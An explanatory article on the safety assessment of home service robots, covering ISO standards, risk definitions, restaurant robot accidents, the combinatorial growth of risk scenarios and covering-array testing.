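# Service robots in homes: the open-world challenge and the combinatorial explosion of risk scenarios

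## What is a service robot, and how is a robot's safety normally analysed?

Service robots are machines that do useful work for people or equipment outside industrial automation. Robot vacuum cleaners are a familiar example, and others mow lawns, carry deliveries, scrub the floors of public buildings or help people with disabilities to eat. Makers have to work out how these machines could hurt someone, and engineers use the same general procedure for robots as for other machinery. They list what could cause harm, judge how severe and how likely each harm is, and then change the machine, fence it off or write warnings until the remaining risk is tolerable. A robot in a private home works among people, furniture and habits that its makers have never seen, and researchers have begun to ask how fully a list of hazards written in advance can cover these conditions.

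### Use, not build

*Robotics* (2021), the current edition of International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 8373, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means performing intended tasks based on the robot's current state and sensor readings, without human intervention. The standard defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator, in practice usually an arm, with at least three programmable axes, used for automation in an industrial environment. A service robot does useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use. ISO's examples of personal use include serving items, cooking, cleaning, grooming and physical support.

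ISO's 2012 definition of a service robot excluded industrial automation, according to *World Robotics 2021* (2021) from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. ISO dropped the exclusion in 2021. IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) points out that this made the definition less clear, because a service robot may now work in industrial automation, but ISO never defines an "industrial environment". The change does not affect a robot in a home kitchen, which is a service robot under either definition.

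Whether a robot counts as industrial or service depends partly on its build. A wheeled cart with no arm cannot be an industrial robot under ISO's definition, so IFR counts the carts that drive around factories as service robots. For an arm, only the use matters. The same arm is an industrial robot when it welds car doors and a service robot when it fries chips, and IFR sees enough arms in service work to give them a separate statistical class. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft of the next vocabulary, now includes a note that the intended use decides whether a robot is industrial, service or medical.

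Intended use also determines who operates a service robot. The IFR divides service robots into professional ones, which need a trained operator, and consumer ones, which a layperson can set up and operate safely without training. Most home robots are consumer robots.

### Hazard, harm, risk and scenario

A robot arm in a foundry lifts metal castings off a conveyor and lays them in a crate. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually cited as ISO 12100, defines the terms used to analyse its safety. Harm is physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and it may be there all the time, like the moving arm, or appear without warning, like a casting that flies out of the gripper. A hazardous situation is any circumstance that exposes a person to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

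ISO's definition of harm covers only people, not pets, property or the environment, so a robot that runs over a cat has caused no harm by that definition. A note in a draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds that the same process can also work for these other kinds of damage.

Hazard and risk are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and very small on the *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a better safeguard between the person and the hazard.

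A hazard can lead to an injury through a course of events. *Risk Assessment*, a set of teaching slides by Haugen and Rausand, gives an example of such a course as a numbered sequence. A shutdown system fails to cut off the gas flow to a flange, the gas ignites, the firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour, and the accident ends with nobody hurt but production stopped for 20 days. If the firefighting system had also failed, the accident would have ended differently, making it a different scenario. For a robot, a risk scenario is a specific combination of task, people, objects and surroundings, together with the course of events that leads to harm. In one possible scenario in the foundry, a worker comes in to sweep while the arm is holding a casting, the gripper loses air pressure, and the casting lands on the worker's foot.

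### Risk as a table of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick turned this into a definition of risk. A risk analysis, they argue, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers make a table with one row per scenario. Row $i$ is a triplet, in which $s_i$ describes the scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. The risk is the whole table:

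$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\qquad i=1,2,\dots,N$$

With invented figures, and with harm measured in lost working days, a very short table for the foundry arm might look like this:

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Lost working days | Probability of at least this much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker clearing a jam cuts a hand on a casting | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2101 |
| The arm restarts during a jam and hits a worker's shoulder | 0.01 | 40 | 0.0101 |
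| The arm pins a worker against a post | 0.0001 | 4,000 (a death) | 0.0001 |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, added from the bottom row up. Plotting these totals against the damage gives a staircase, which Kaplan and Garrick smooth into a "risk curve".

They object to the popular formula "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". The table shows why. Each row multiplies out to 0.4 lost days a year, and nobody responsible for that arm would regard a cut hand and a death as equal problems. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still characterises risk by both quantities and cites the 1981 paper for it. The triplet has reached robotics too. Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, start from it to rate the danger to a person working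 beside a robot arm. (They define a hazard as a scenario with its probability. Kaplan and Garrick pair the scenario with its consequence instead, which fits better with the idea that a hazard exists however unlikely the harm.)

Each row of the table represents a category of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's example, "pipe break", covers breaks of many sizes. Similarly, "the arm hits a worker" covers both a nudge and a blow at full speed. The number of rows therefore depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. A scenario that no row covers adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely it is.

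Critics made this second point about the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents. They said that the real list of scenarios is infinite, any written list is finite, and the danger lies in what nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick grant that this is a fair point about the method, but reply that it applies equally to any alternative to building reactors. They propose adding one more row, $s_{N+1}$, labelled "other", for everything not yet on the list. The analyst then has to estimate the row's probability from the evidence, which always includes the fact that nothing in the row has happened yet, since it would otherwise have a row of its own. Kaplan and Garrick would use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much weight to give this fact. Presumably it deserves more weight for a machine with a long record of varied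 use than for a new one.

### The procedure, on one fenced arm

ISO 12100 requires a machine's designer to take five steps in order: determine the machine's limits, identify the hazards and hazardous situations, estimate the risk of each, evaluate whether that risk needs reducing, and then remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The 2010 edition is still the published one, but ISO is revising it. The German standards body DIN set a deadline of 14 September 2026 for public comment on the latest draft (*Safety of machinery*, 2026). The 2025 draft keeps the same five steps.

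The analysis starts by setting the machine's limits, which are of three main kinds. Use limits cover the intended use, the people around the machine and their training. They also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses the designer did not intend but that follow from readily predictable human behaviour. For the foundry arm, the intended use is moving castings of up to, say, 20 kg in automatic mode, plus a manual mode in which a technician teaches it new positions. The people are trained operators, maintenance staff and the occasional visitor. A foreseeable misuse would be an operator reaching in to free a stuck casting without stopping the arm, to save time. ISO's 2025 draft excludes from the assessment both illegal misuse and behaviour that nobody could readily predict.

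Space limits cover the range of movement, the room that people need around the machine, the position of the controls and the power supply. In ISO's draft vocabulary, the maximum space is everything that the arm, its gripper and its load can sweep through. The restricted space is the part of it that remains once limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, reduce the arm's movement. The safeguarded space is where safeguards are active, which for this arm means inside the fence. Time limits state how long the machine and its wearing parts should last and how often they need service. The designer can add other limits, such as the temperature range or the properties of the castings. All later steps assume these limits, much as the safety case for a self-driving car assumes an operational design domain, the conditions under which the car is designed to function.

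Next the designer looks for hazards at each stage of the machine's life, from transport and installation to scrapping. The ISO draft lists a minimum of fifteen tasks to examine, including teaching, feeding the machine, clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop, cleaning and repair. For each task, the designer considers both normal operation and malfunctions, whether from an odd-sized workpiece, a broken part, a software error or a damaged floor. The draft adds unintended "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to these causes. The designer also considers how people might behave, such as acting on reflex, losing concentration or taking the easiest way to do a task.

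Robots can also be dangerous outside production, such as during maintenance. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page by the American workplace safety regulator, points to a case in a 1984 government publication. A worker entered a robot's working range to do maintenance, and the robot pinned the worker between its back and a steel safety pole. An analysis that covered only the lifting of parts would have missed this danger.

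The designer estimates the risk of each hazardous situation in turn, based on the severity and probability of harm. Severity may be slight, serious or fatal. Probability depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how often the dangerous event occurs, and whether a person could avoid or limit the harm. Suppose workers enter the foundry cell several times a shift to clear jams, a sensor restarts the arm as soon as the conveyor is clear, and the arm moves faster than anyone can step back. The designer must consider the worst injury that could realistically follow, even if it is improbable, and here that is death. ISO concedes that many applications allow only a qualitative estimate, so designers often rate probability using what Katranis and colleagues describe as categories like "very likely" or "rare". ISO also warns against treating a clean accident record as a sign of low risk.

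The next step, evaluation, is to judge whether the risk is tolerable. For an unfenced arm with a self-restarting conveyor it clearly isn't, so the designer moves on to risk reduction, which follows a set order.

The first step in reducing risk is to change the machine's design. The designer can limit the arm's force, mass or speed, widen a gap so that a body fits through it instead of getting trapped, or reshape the conveyor so that castings stop jamming and nobody needs to go in. Design comes first because, according to the ISO draft, a property of the machine is likely to stay effective, while experience has shown that even good guards can fail or be defeated and that people may not follow instructions.

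An arm that swings 20 kg of metal at working speed is still dangerous even with a safer design, so the next step is to add guards. The foundry puts up a fence with an interlocked gate. Opening the gate stops the arm, which cannot run until the gate is closed. Closing the gate allows the arm to run again but does not by itself start it. Warning signs, a handbook and training come last, to address the remaining risk. ISO does not accept this information as a substitute for safer design or guards.

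The designer repeats this process after each measure to check whether it has created a new hazard. The gate creates one, because a worker may be inside the fence when a colleague shuts it and presses start. The designer adds this hazard to the list and might address it with a sensor that detects anyone in the danger zone. ISO's draft lists several conditions for finishing, including that the designer has considered "all operating conditions and all intervention procedures". Standards for particular types of machine, such as ISO 13482 for service robots, add details specific to that type to this general procedure.

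### Starting from functions

In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), experts list hazards, estimate the risk of each and decide how to reduce it. This description also fits ISO 12100, but the form of HARA used in the car industry starts from the product's functions. The experts write down what the system is supposed to do, ask how each function could fail, and consider each failure in the situations where it might occur.

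One function of a home robot might be "carry an object". The robot could drop the object, grip it too hard, fail to release it or take it to the wrong place. Dropping a full saucepan in an empty hallway makes a mess, but at the top of the stairs it could kill a toddler below, so the experts rate the failure together with the situation. ISO 12100 overlaps with this method, since under the 2025 draft designers should consider the machine's functions when they identify hazards, but the standard starts from the limits of the machine and the tasks of the people around it.

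### Open worlds and unstructured places

Both procedures depend on what the designer can know about the place of use. In a closed world, the designer's model contains every thing, person and event that can occur. Chess is an example, because the rules fix the board, the pieces and every legal move. In an open world, the model does not contain everything that can occur. On a playground, the unmodelled things might include a stray dog, a burst pipe or a game the children have just invented.

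A structured environment is one that somebody has set up for the task and keeps that way, such as library shelves where every book has a number and a slot. An unstructured environment, such as a family kitchen, is one that nobody has arranged for the robot and that other people keep changing. A structured environment can still be an open world, since a reader can faint between the library shelves. The foundry cell is structured because engineers laid it out around the arm. Its fence also brings it close to a closed world, since the model needs little more than castings, a conveyor, a crate and a gate that stops the arm when somebody opens it.

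## What changes when a robot moves from a factory into a home?

The designer of the foundry cell knows who will enter it, what the arm will lift and where everything will stand. A program sets the task, a supervisor is on shift, and somebody assesses the risks of that cell. The maker of a home robot lacks most of this knowledge.

### People, objects and rooms

A risk analysis for a factory robot can assume that the people near the arm are trained and know what it does. At home, the robot meets toddlers, grandparents, guests and pets. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to write hazard scenarios for home robots, based on risk factors that experts defined in advance. In these definitions, a toddler is 70 to 95 cm tall, falls often, puts things in the mouth and has fingers that fit into a 5 mm gap. A person of 65 or older sees less in dim light,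 reacts more slowly to movement and loses balance more easily when something disturbs the upper body. A joint too narrow for an adult's finger can therefore still trap a toddler's, and a nudge that a factory worker would barely notice could make an older person fall.

The same adult is also more likely to notice a warning at some times of day than at others. ARGOS lists both drowsiness and distraction, and a sound must be 15 to 20 decibels louder before a person wearing headphones reacts to it. A warning beep that works at breakfast may go unheard an hour later. Pets change direction without warning, and a cat that runs under the robot's wheels could make it drop a pan on somebody's foot.

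Some people will attack the robot. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes delivery robots that people in American cities have kicked, beaten and defaced. A factory can discipline a worker who does this. Designers might exclude street vandalism from the risk assessment because it is illegal misuse, but that reason doesn't apply to a four-year-old hitting the family robot with a toy hammer, which is legal and predictable.

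The foundry arm handles one kind of object, within a weight limit, but a home contains thousands of kinds. Their dangerous properties are often ones a robot's designer would not check. In one of Chen and colleagues' test scenarios, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. A language model without ARGOS's list of properties treated the rose as a generic obstacle and limited the robot's speed to under 0.1 m/s, although a thorn can pop a balloon at any speed. An object's state also matters, since a saucepan may be empty, full of cold water or full of boiling oil.

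Engineers bolt the conveyor to the floor in the foundry, but a family rearranges its home all day. Chen and colleagues call a walkway cluttered if a two-metre stretch has three or more loose objects on the floor and less than 70 cm of free width. Somebody with a walking frame needs 90 cm and cannot step over anything higher than 2 cm. Even a stationary robot in the hallway could keep that person from reaching the toilet, or the front door in a fire. Conditions in a room can also affect the robot's sensors. Thick steam can block more than half of the infrared light that many depth cameras use, so the robot may see poorly when it reaches for the handle of a boiling pot.

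Homes are partly predictable. Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues (2025), in *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities*, point out that domestic kitchens often have comparable layouts and recurring tasks. A designer can safely assume that a kitchen has a sink and a worktop, but not that the floor between them is clear.

### Tasks that somebody makes up on the spot

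A factory robot repeats a program. When the job changes, a technician teaches the arm new positions, and somebody can review the risks before production restarts. Function-based HARA relies on the job being set before the review, because it starts from a list of functions. Chen and colleagues argue that a robot that takes spoken requests has no such list. Its owner can ask for anything, and the robot works out what to do after the experts have finished their review.

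Martorana and colleagues note that most personal service robots in use still have fixed instructions, written for their particular hardware. A robot vacuum cleaner has so few functions that its maker can go through them one by one. But spoken requests are becoming practical. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes robots in which a general-purpose AI model interprets a request, chooses skills such as grasping or walking, and checks the result. On many benchmarks in an early evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat controllers trained for robotics, without extra training for the individual tasks. Benchmarks are very different from a family kitchen, and Grid Robotics lists slow reactions, unpredictable surroundings and irreversible consequences among the remaining constraints.

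Much of the danger when a robot carries an object depends on which object it brings to whom. The same movement could bring an adult a glass of water, a toddler a bottle of drain cleaner or a guest with a nut allergy a bowl of cashews. One objection to Chen and colleagues is that the robot still has a fairly short list of functions (grasp, carry, place, push and pour), which experts can assess before anyone buys it. They can assess the mechanics this way, since a weak gripper drops things whatever the owner asks for. But an expert who asks only how a function could fail would miss the danger to the toddler and the guest, because the robot carries the object correctly in both cases.

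Even simple functions can be safe or dangerous depending on the context. The Robot Report lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night among the first functions of NEO, a humanoid home robot from the American company 1X. Turning off the lights could make somebody on the stairs fall, and opening the front door could let a toddler run into the road.

An owner can also change a request while the robot is carrying it out. Grid Robotics describes an owner who asks for a red cup and then, as the robot is grasping it, asks for the blue one. Before the robot reaches for the blue cup, its software has to cancel the first action and confirm that the arm has stopped and the robot is in a suitable position. If the robot were holding a full kettle instead of a cup, someone would have to work out which positions are suitable. Chen and colleagues count a repeated request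 as a risk factor, because an owner who gives the same command twice within ten seconds may be in a hurry, or the robot may have failed to respond.

### One request: soup at the table

Suppose a parent asks a robot to bring hot soup to the table while a child is playing nearby. Chen and colleagues use almost the same request as their main example. The parent mentions only the soup and the table, but the risk also depends on other things. In the table below, the middle column follows Chen and colleagues' descriptions, and the last column applies them to this request.

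| Risk factor | What it means | What it adds to the soup request |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 80 to 120 cm tall, can accelerate sideways at over 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds | The child may enter the robot's path before it can stop |
| Hot liquid | A source of burns, and unstable when the robot brakes | A spill can injure without any collision |
| Delivery | The robot must let go just as the recipient takes hold | The bowl may fall between gripper and hand |
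| Clutter | Loose objects that leave less than 70 cm of free width | Toys on the floor push the robot's path closer to the child |
| Threshold | A step of 1.5 to 5 cm between two floors | A jolt spills the soup |
| No supervision | Nobody present who can watch and step in | Nobody calls the child away |

Each factor can be present or absent, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

The factors also interact. An emergency stop is a sensible protection for most moving machines, but in the scenario that ARGOS generated, it causes the injury. The child darts sideways, the robot brakes hard, and the hot soup spills and scalds the child. ARGOS then produced a safety requirement that a robot carrying something hot must brake more gently.

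For a rough calculation with invented figures, suppose a robot carrying a bowl of soup moves at 0.6 m/s. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it stops within 0.2 seconds and 6 cm. If it brakes at 0.6 m/s² to avoid spilling the soup, it needs one second and 30 cm. A child who starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers about 4 cm in the first case and a metre in the second. Gentle braking makes a spill less likely but a collision more likely, and the collision could spill the soup anyway. A lid on the bowl looks better than either braking rule, and it fits ISO's preference for changing the design first.

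A very similar accident happened in a South Korean restaurant on 14 November 2026. *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중* (김, 2026) reports the parent's account. A child standing in the aisle looked back for a moment as a serving robot approached with galbitang, a beef rib soup. The child turned to walk on and bumped into the robot, and hot soup fell on the child's arm. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) gives the injury as second-degree burns. The parent says the hospital expects a year of outpatient treatment. The parent thinks a cover, or a lower shelf for hot dishes, would have prevented the accident, and is pursuing a criminal complaint.

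Chen and colleagues had described a scenario with a child, a robot and hot soup nine months before this accident. The accident therefore suggests that a robot can go into service without protection against a scenario that experts can easily foresee. It does little to show that some scenarios are beyond any expert's imagination.

### Who watches the robot, and who assesses it?

Foundry operators work within reach of a stop button. A home robot may work while everyone is out, or while the only person at home is a baby or a bedridden patient it is supposed to help. Some makers offer remote operators, but they cannot pick up a child. The delay before someone can step in is enough to create new risk scenarios. If a hot pan falls on the floor, an adult in the kitchen can deal with it, but if only a toddler is there, the pan remains a burn risk for the next hour.

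A restaurant falls between a factory and a home because it has staff but no control over its customers. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026) describes a lawsuit in Chaozhou, China. In March 2024, a serving robot knocked over a child under four who was running around a restaurant, and the child was cut at the left eyebrow. The restaurant argued that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its duty to keep customers safe, but that the child's guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to pay half of the loss. In a private home, the family is both the guardian and the operator of the premises.

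The risk assessment also changes. Manufacturers usually sell an industrial arm without a gripper, a safety fence or an assigned task. A specialist company called an integrator adds these and assesses the finished installation on site, where it can measure the gap between the arm and the nearest post. The maker of a consumer robot does a single assessment that has to cover every home where the robot will work. Nobody visits each home to check the stairs or repeats the assessment when the family has a second child or moves the sofa.

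A single assessment for all homes can be more thorough, because the maker of 10,000 identical robots can afford far more analysis than the integrator of one foundry cell. The maker can also learn from an accident in one home and send a software update to all the others. But updates can make the assessment outdated. According to The Robot Report, 1X has said that NEO will gain abilities with every update, so the robot may soon do things it could not do when 1X assessed it.

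### Incidents in public places

Many of the recent robot incidents reported in the press happened in restaurants, shops and streets, where bystanders film them. Accidents in homes have fewer witnesses, so incidents in public places are currently the closest evidence for the risks in homes.

In March 2026, a video spread online showing a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, hitting a table and knocking chopsticks and condiments onto the floor. Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. According to WOWO's *AI Robot Incident Sends Tableware Flying at Restaurant*, the company explained that the robot was too close to the table because a customer had asked for it to be there. The routine needed free space, which the customer's request removed. Staff also struggled to stop the robot. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware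 during live performance*, describes an employee holding the robot with one hand and apparently searching a phone app for the controls with the other, while two colleagues joined in. 이 (2026) reports in *(영상)“춤추다 접시 날려” 서빙 로봇, 소름돋는 돌발 행동…직원들 ‘질질’* that the robot had no button to cut the power.

The same article describes an incident in Macau, where an educational institution was using a humanoid robot for publicity. The robot could not get past a woman in her seventies in a narrow street, so it stopped behind her. She had been looking at her phone, and was so startled when she noticed the robot that she went to hospital, though she later went home without serious problems. Stopping is the usual safe behaviour for a robot that cannot continue. The robot neither touched the woman nor broke down, so an analysis limited to collisions and faults would have shown nothing wrong.

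In June 2026 a robot dog hit a two-year-old girl on the forehead outside a robot shop in Wuhan. According to the family's account, reported by 方, another child was steering the dog and the girl had crouched down to play with it. The shop said it does not normally let very young children try the robots and its staff stand beside any child who is steering. These precautions were aimed mainly at children operating the robots, whereas the injured girl was a bystander.

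A humanoid robot performing martial arts at a public show in China's Xinjiang region kicked a small child in the stomach. Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) identifies the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and cites local reports that the child was not seriously hurt. Philenews' *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλωτσάει κατά λάθος μικρό παιδί (βίντεο)*, apparently about the same video, mentions dozens of small children close to the robot. Hitting a bystander is an obvious hazard for a kicking robot, and keeping the audience a few metres back would have prevented it. The Haidilao and Macau incidents are better examples of surprises, because in each a customer or passer-by did something ordinary that changed the effect of the robot's normal behaviour.

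No manufacturer appears to have announced a change to its robot after any of these incidents or the soup accident. The Wuhan shop did promise to put up a fence and mark out a separate area for trying the robots. Factories solve the problem the same way, by keeping people and robots apart, but this would not work for a robot that has to bring people their meals.

Outsiders cannot easily learn from such incidents. Zheng Fei, a law professor whom 方 quotes, says companies hold the operating logs and main technical data, which injured people struggle to obtain. A bystander's video shows the injury but not whether the robot failed to detect the child or received a wrong command. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance allowing people to ask a court to collect evidence they cannot get themselves. This may help in lawsuits, but it does not give other robot makers a scenario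 to add to their own lists.

### Home robots on sale in late 2026

Single-purpose machines such as robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale for years, but general-purpose home robots are only just arriving. The best-known, 1X's NEO, is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, production has started at a factory in Hayward, California, and 1X planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026. Customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Notebookcheck reports that SwitchBot announced a household robot, possibly a cheaper rival to NEO, at the CES trade show in 2026.

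1X claims that NEO can act "across countless scenarios", but independent reports describe a much more limited robot. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO completed no tasks on its own when the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with it at the company's headquarters in October 2025. A person in a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout. SMARTmania describes an early press trial in which NEO, also under human control, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

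Those trials are old for this field. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has since said that NEO would do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that in early 2026 the robot probably couldn't do a task longer than 30 seconds by itself.

If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot remotely, so its tasks are already open-ended even though it has few skills of its own. NEO is also strong enough for these tasks to matter. SlashGear reports that it can carry 55 pounds (about 25 kg), more than the heaviest casting in the foundry example.

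1X lets owners mark rooms that NEO must not enter and, according to SMARTmania, blocks cooking completely at first. But fetching items is one of NEO's first functions, so a parent could still cook soup and ask NEO to bring it to the table, unless 1X also blocks hot dishes.

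## How fast does the number of risk scenarios grow?

Each of the six risk factors in the soup request can be present or absent. The child may be there or not, which makes two cases. In each of these the soup may be hot or cold, which makes four, and every further factor doubles the count, so all six give 64 combinations. In general, $n$ risk factors with $v$ possible values each can combine in

$$\underbrace{v\times v\times\dots\times v}_{n\text{ times}}=v^{n}$$

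ways. If the factors have different numbers of values, the total is the product of those numbers. Because the number of factors is the exponent, a few extra factors matter far more than they would in a sum.

### A factory cell and a home

A hypothetical factory cell has four factors with three values each. The casting is light, medium or heavy; the arm is in automatic mode, in manual mode or stopped; the conveyor is running, jammed or empty; and the person inside the fence is an operator, a technician or nobody. That makes $3^4=81$ combinations, which an expert who spends one minute on each can review in 81 minutes.

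Another invented home has twelve factors with five values each. The factors could be the nearest person, what that person is doing, who is supervising, the pets, the object being carried, its temperature, its container, the recipient, the room, the floor, the light and the noise. That gives $5^{12}=244{,}140{,}625$ combinations. At a minute each, an expert working 1,800 hours a year would need about 2,260 years to get through them. Many combinations are impossible or silly, but even if the expert could discard 99% of them instantly, the rest would take more than 22 years. A thirteenth factor with five values would increase the time for the full set fivefold, to about 11,300 years.

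These totals depend heavily on how finely the analyst divides each factor. With three values per factor instead of five, the same home has 531,441 combinations, or about five years of work. With two values it has 4,096, or two working weeks. The figure of 244 million therefore reflects the chosen divisions and is not a measurement of a real home. A maker can always shorten the list by merging values, but the list then loses distinctions. If the only values for a person are "child" and "adult", the list no longer separates a toddler, whose finger fits into a 5 mm gap, from a ten-year-old.

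### Adding time

The twelve factors describe a single moment, but a risk scenario also includes a sequence of events. For example, a robot that mops the kitchen before carrying soup across it has to cross a wet floor, which it would avoid by carrying the soup first. With 20 possible tasks, there are $20^3=8{,}000$ sequences of three tasks, counting repeats. Combined with the 244 million settings, that makes about two trillion scenarios, even if nothing else in the home changes during the three tasks. If all twelve factors can change between tasks, the count is about $10^{29}$.

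Events multiply in a similar way. Ten events that each happen once can occur in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ different orders.

### Too many to list, or impossible to list?

Chen and colleagues use "combinatorial explosion", "effectively infinite" and "non-enumerable" interchangeably to describe the risks of home robots, but the terms have different meanings. The number of combinations in a combinatorial explosion can be enormous and still finite. A computer that writes a million combinations per second would list all 244 million in about four minutes. Assessing them would take much longer, but more staff or faster computers would help.

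The endless ways an owner can phrase a request don't make the list of risk scenarios infinite either, because different phrasings can lead to the same physical action. The robot grips the same bowl whether the owner says "bring me the soup" or "I'd like my soup now".

A list of scenarios can also be incomplete because nobody has identified one of the factors, and extra labour and computing power don't fix that. If none of the twelve factors records whether an object is sharp, the rose that pops a balloon is missing from all 244 million combinations. Once somebody notices that sharpness matters, perhaps after an accident, it becomes the thirteenth factor and multiplies the number of combinations by five. Until then, the rose scenario belongs in Kaplan and Garrick's row for "other". Statistical methods can estimate how much remains unseen, but they can't identify it.

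So the two problems need different answers, and there is a good one for the problem of sheer numbers.

### Covering pairs and triples

A toddler next to a pan of boiling oil is in danger regardless of the light or noise. This pair fixes two of the twelve factors and leaves the other ten free, so it occurs in $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ combinations. An expert who writes a single row for the pair covers all of them, at least roughly.

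If harm usually needs only a few factors together, it is enough to examine every combination of $t$ factors, where $t$ is two, three or some other small number. The count is

$$\binom{n}{t}\times v^{t}$$

where $\binom{n}{t}$ is the number of ways to pick $t$ factors out of $n$. The home has 66 ways to pick two factors and 25 combinations of values for each, which makes 1,650 pairs. It has 220 ways to pick three factors and 125 combinations of values for each, which makes 27,500 triples. At a minute each, the pairs take 27.5 hours and the triples about three months.

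Testing can be quicker still, because each test sets all twelve factors at once and so covers 66 pairs and 220 triples. If no test repeated a pair, $1{,}650/66=25$ tests would cover them all. Likewise, 125 tests would cover all triples. In general, covering every combination of $t$ factors with $v$ values each takes at least $v^t$ tests. Some repetition is usually unavoidable, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that real test sets may need up to two or three times this minimum.

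Mathematicians call such a set of tests a covering array. Each row is a test, each column is a factor, and every combination of values for any $t$ columns appears in at least one row. Here is one for pairs, with three factors of two values each:

| Test | Person nearby | Soup | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult | Cold | Clear |
| 2 | Adult | Hot | Cluttered |
| 3 | Child | Cold | Cluttered |
| 4 | Child | Hot | Clear |

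Four tests replace eight, and any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values. But no test includes all three of a child, hot soup and a cluttered floor. If an accident happens only when all three are present, these tests can't reveal it.

The savings from testing only small combinations grow with the number of factors. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the American standards institute NIST, describes a panel of 34 on-off switches with 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests are needed to cover every setting of any three switches, and 85 to cover every setting of any four. For $n$ factors with $v$ values each, the number of tests that cover every combination of $t$ factors grows in proportion to $v^t\log n$. The thirteenth factor therefore multiplies the full list of home scenarios by five but adds only about 3% to the tests. Raising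 $t$ adds many more tests. With five values per factor, each increase of one in $t$ multiplies the minimum by five, from 25 tests for pairs to 15,625 for combinations of six.

Engineers can generate these arrays with programs such as NIST's ACTS, one of several listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). ACTS can take account of values that exclude each other, such as an empty bowl and hot soup.

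The same idea works for the order of events. Two tests, one running all the events in any order and the other running them in reverse, cover both orders of every pair. For ten events, 14 tests cover every possible order of any three, whereas testing every order of all ten would take 3.6 million tests. Kuhn and colleagues report on a laptop system with eight steps, such as starting the computer and connecting devices by hand. About 7,000 of the 40,320 possible orders were valid and different enough to matter, and the testers used 19 tests.

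### How many factors trigger a software failure?

All of this depends on how many factors must usually combine to cause harm. In 1999, NIST researchers began studying the equivalent question for software by reading error reports and counting how many conditions had to coincide before a program failed. If a microwave oven's software fails only when the power is set to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, the number is two.

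The guide by Kuhn and colleagues puts six such studies side by side. The figures are the percentage of failures that need at most the given number of factors:

| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
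| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page last updated in June 2025, reports that no failure needing more than six has been found since. NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but says this can't guarantee finding every defect.

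The studies differ more than the last column suggests. Testing every pair of factors would catch 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 53% of those in the collision-avoidance software, where researchers had planted the errors. Testing every triple would still miss about a quarter of the planted errors. Chen and colleagues tested ARGOS with at most three factors at a time, so their tests may also have missed failures.

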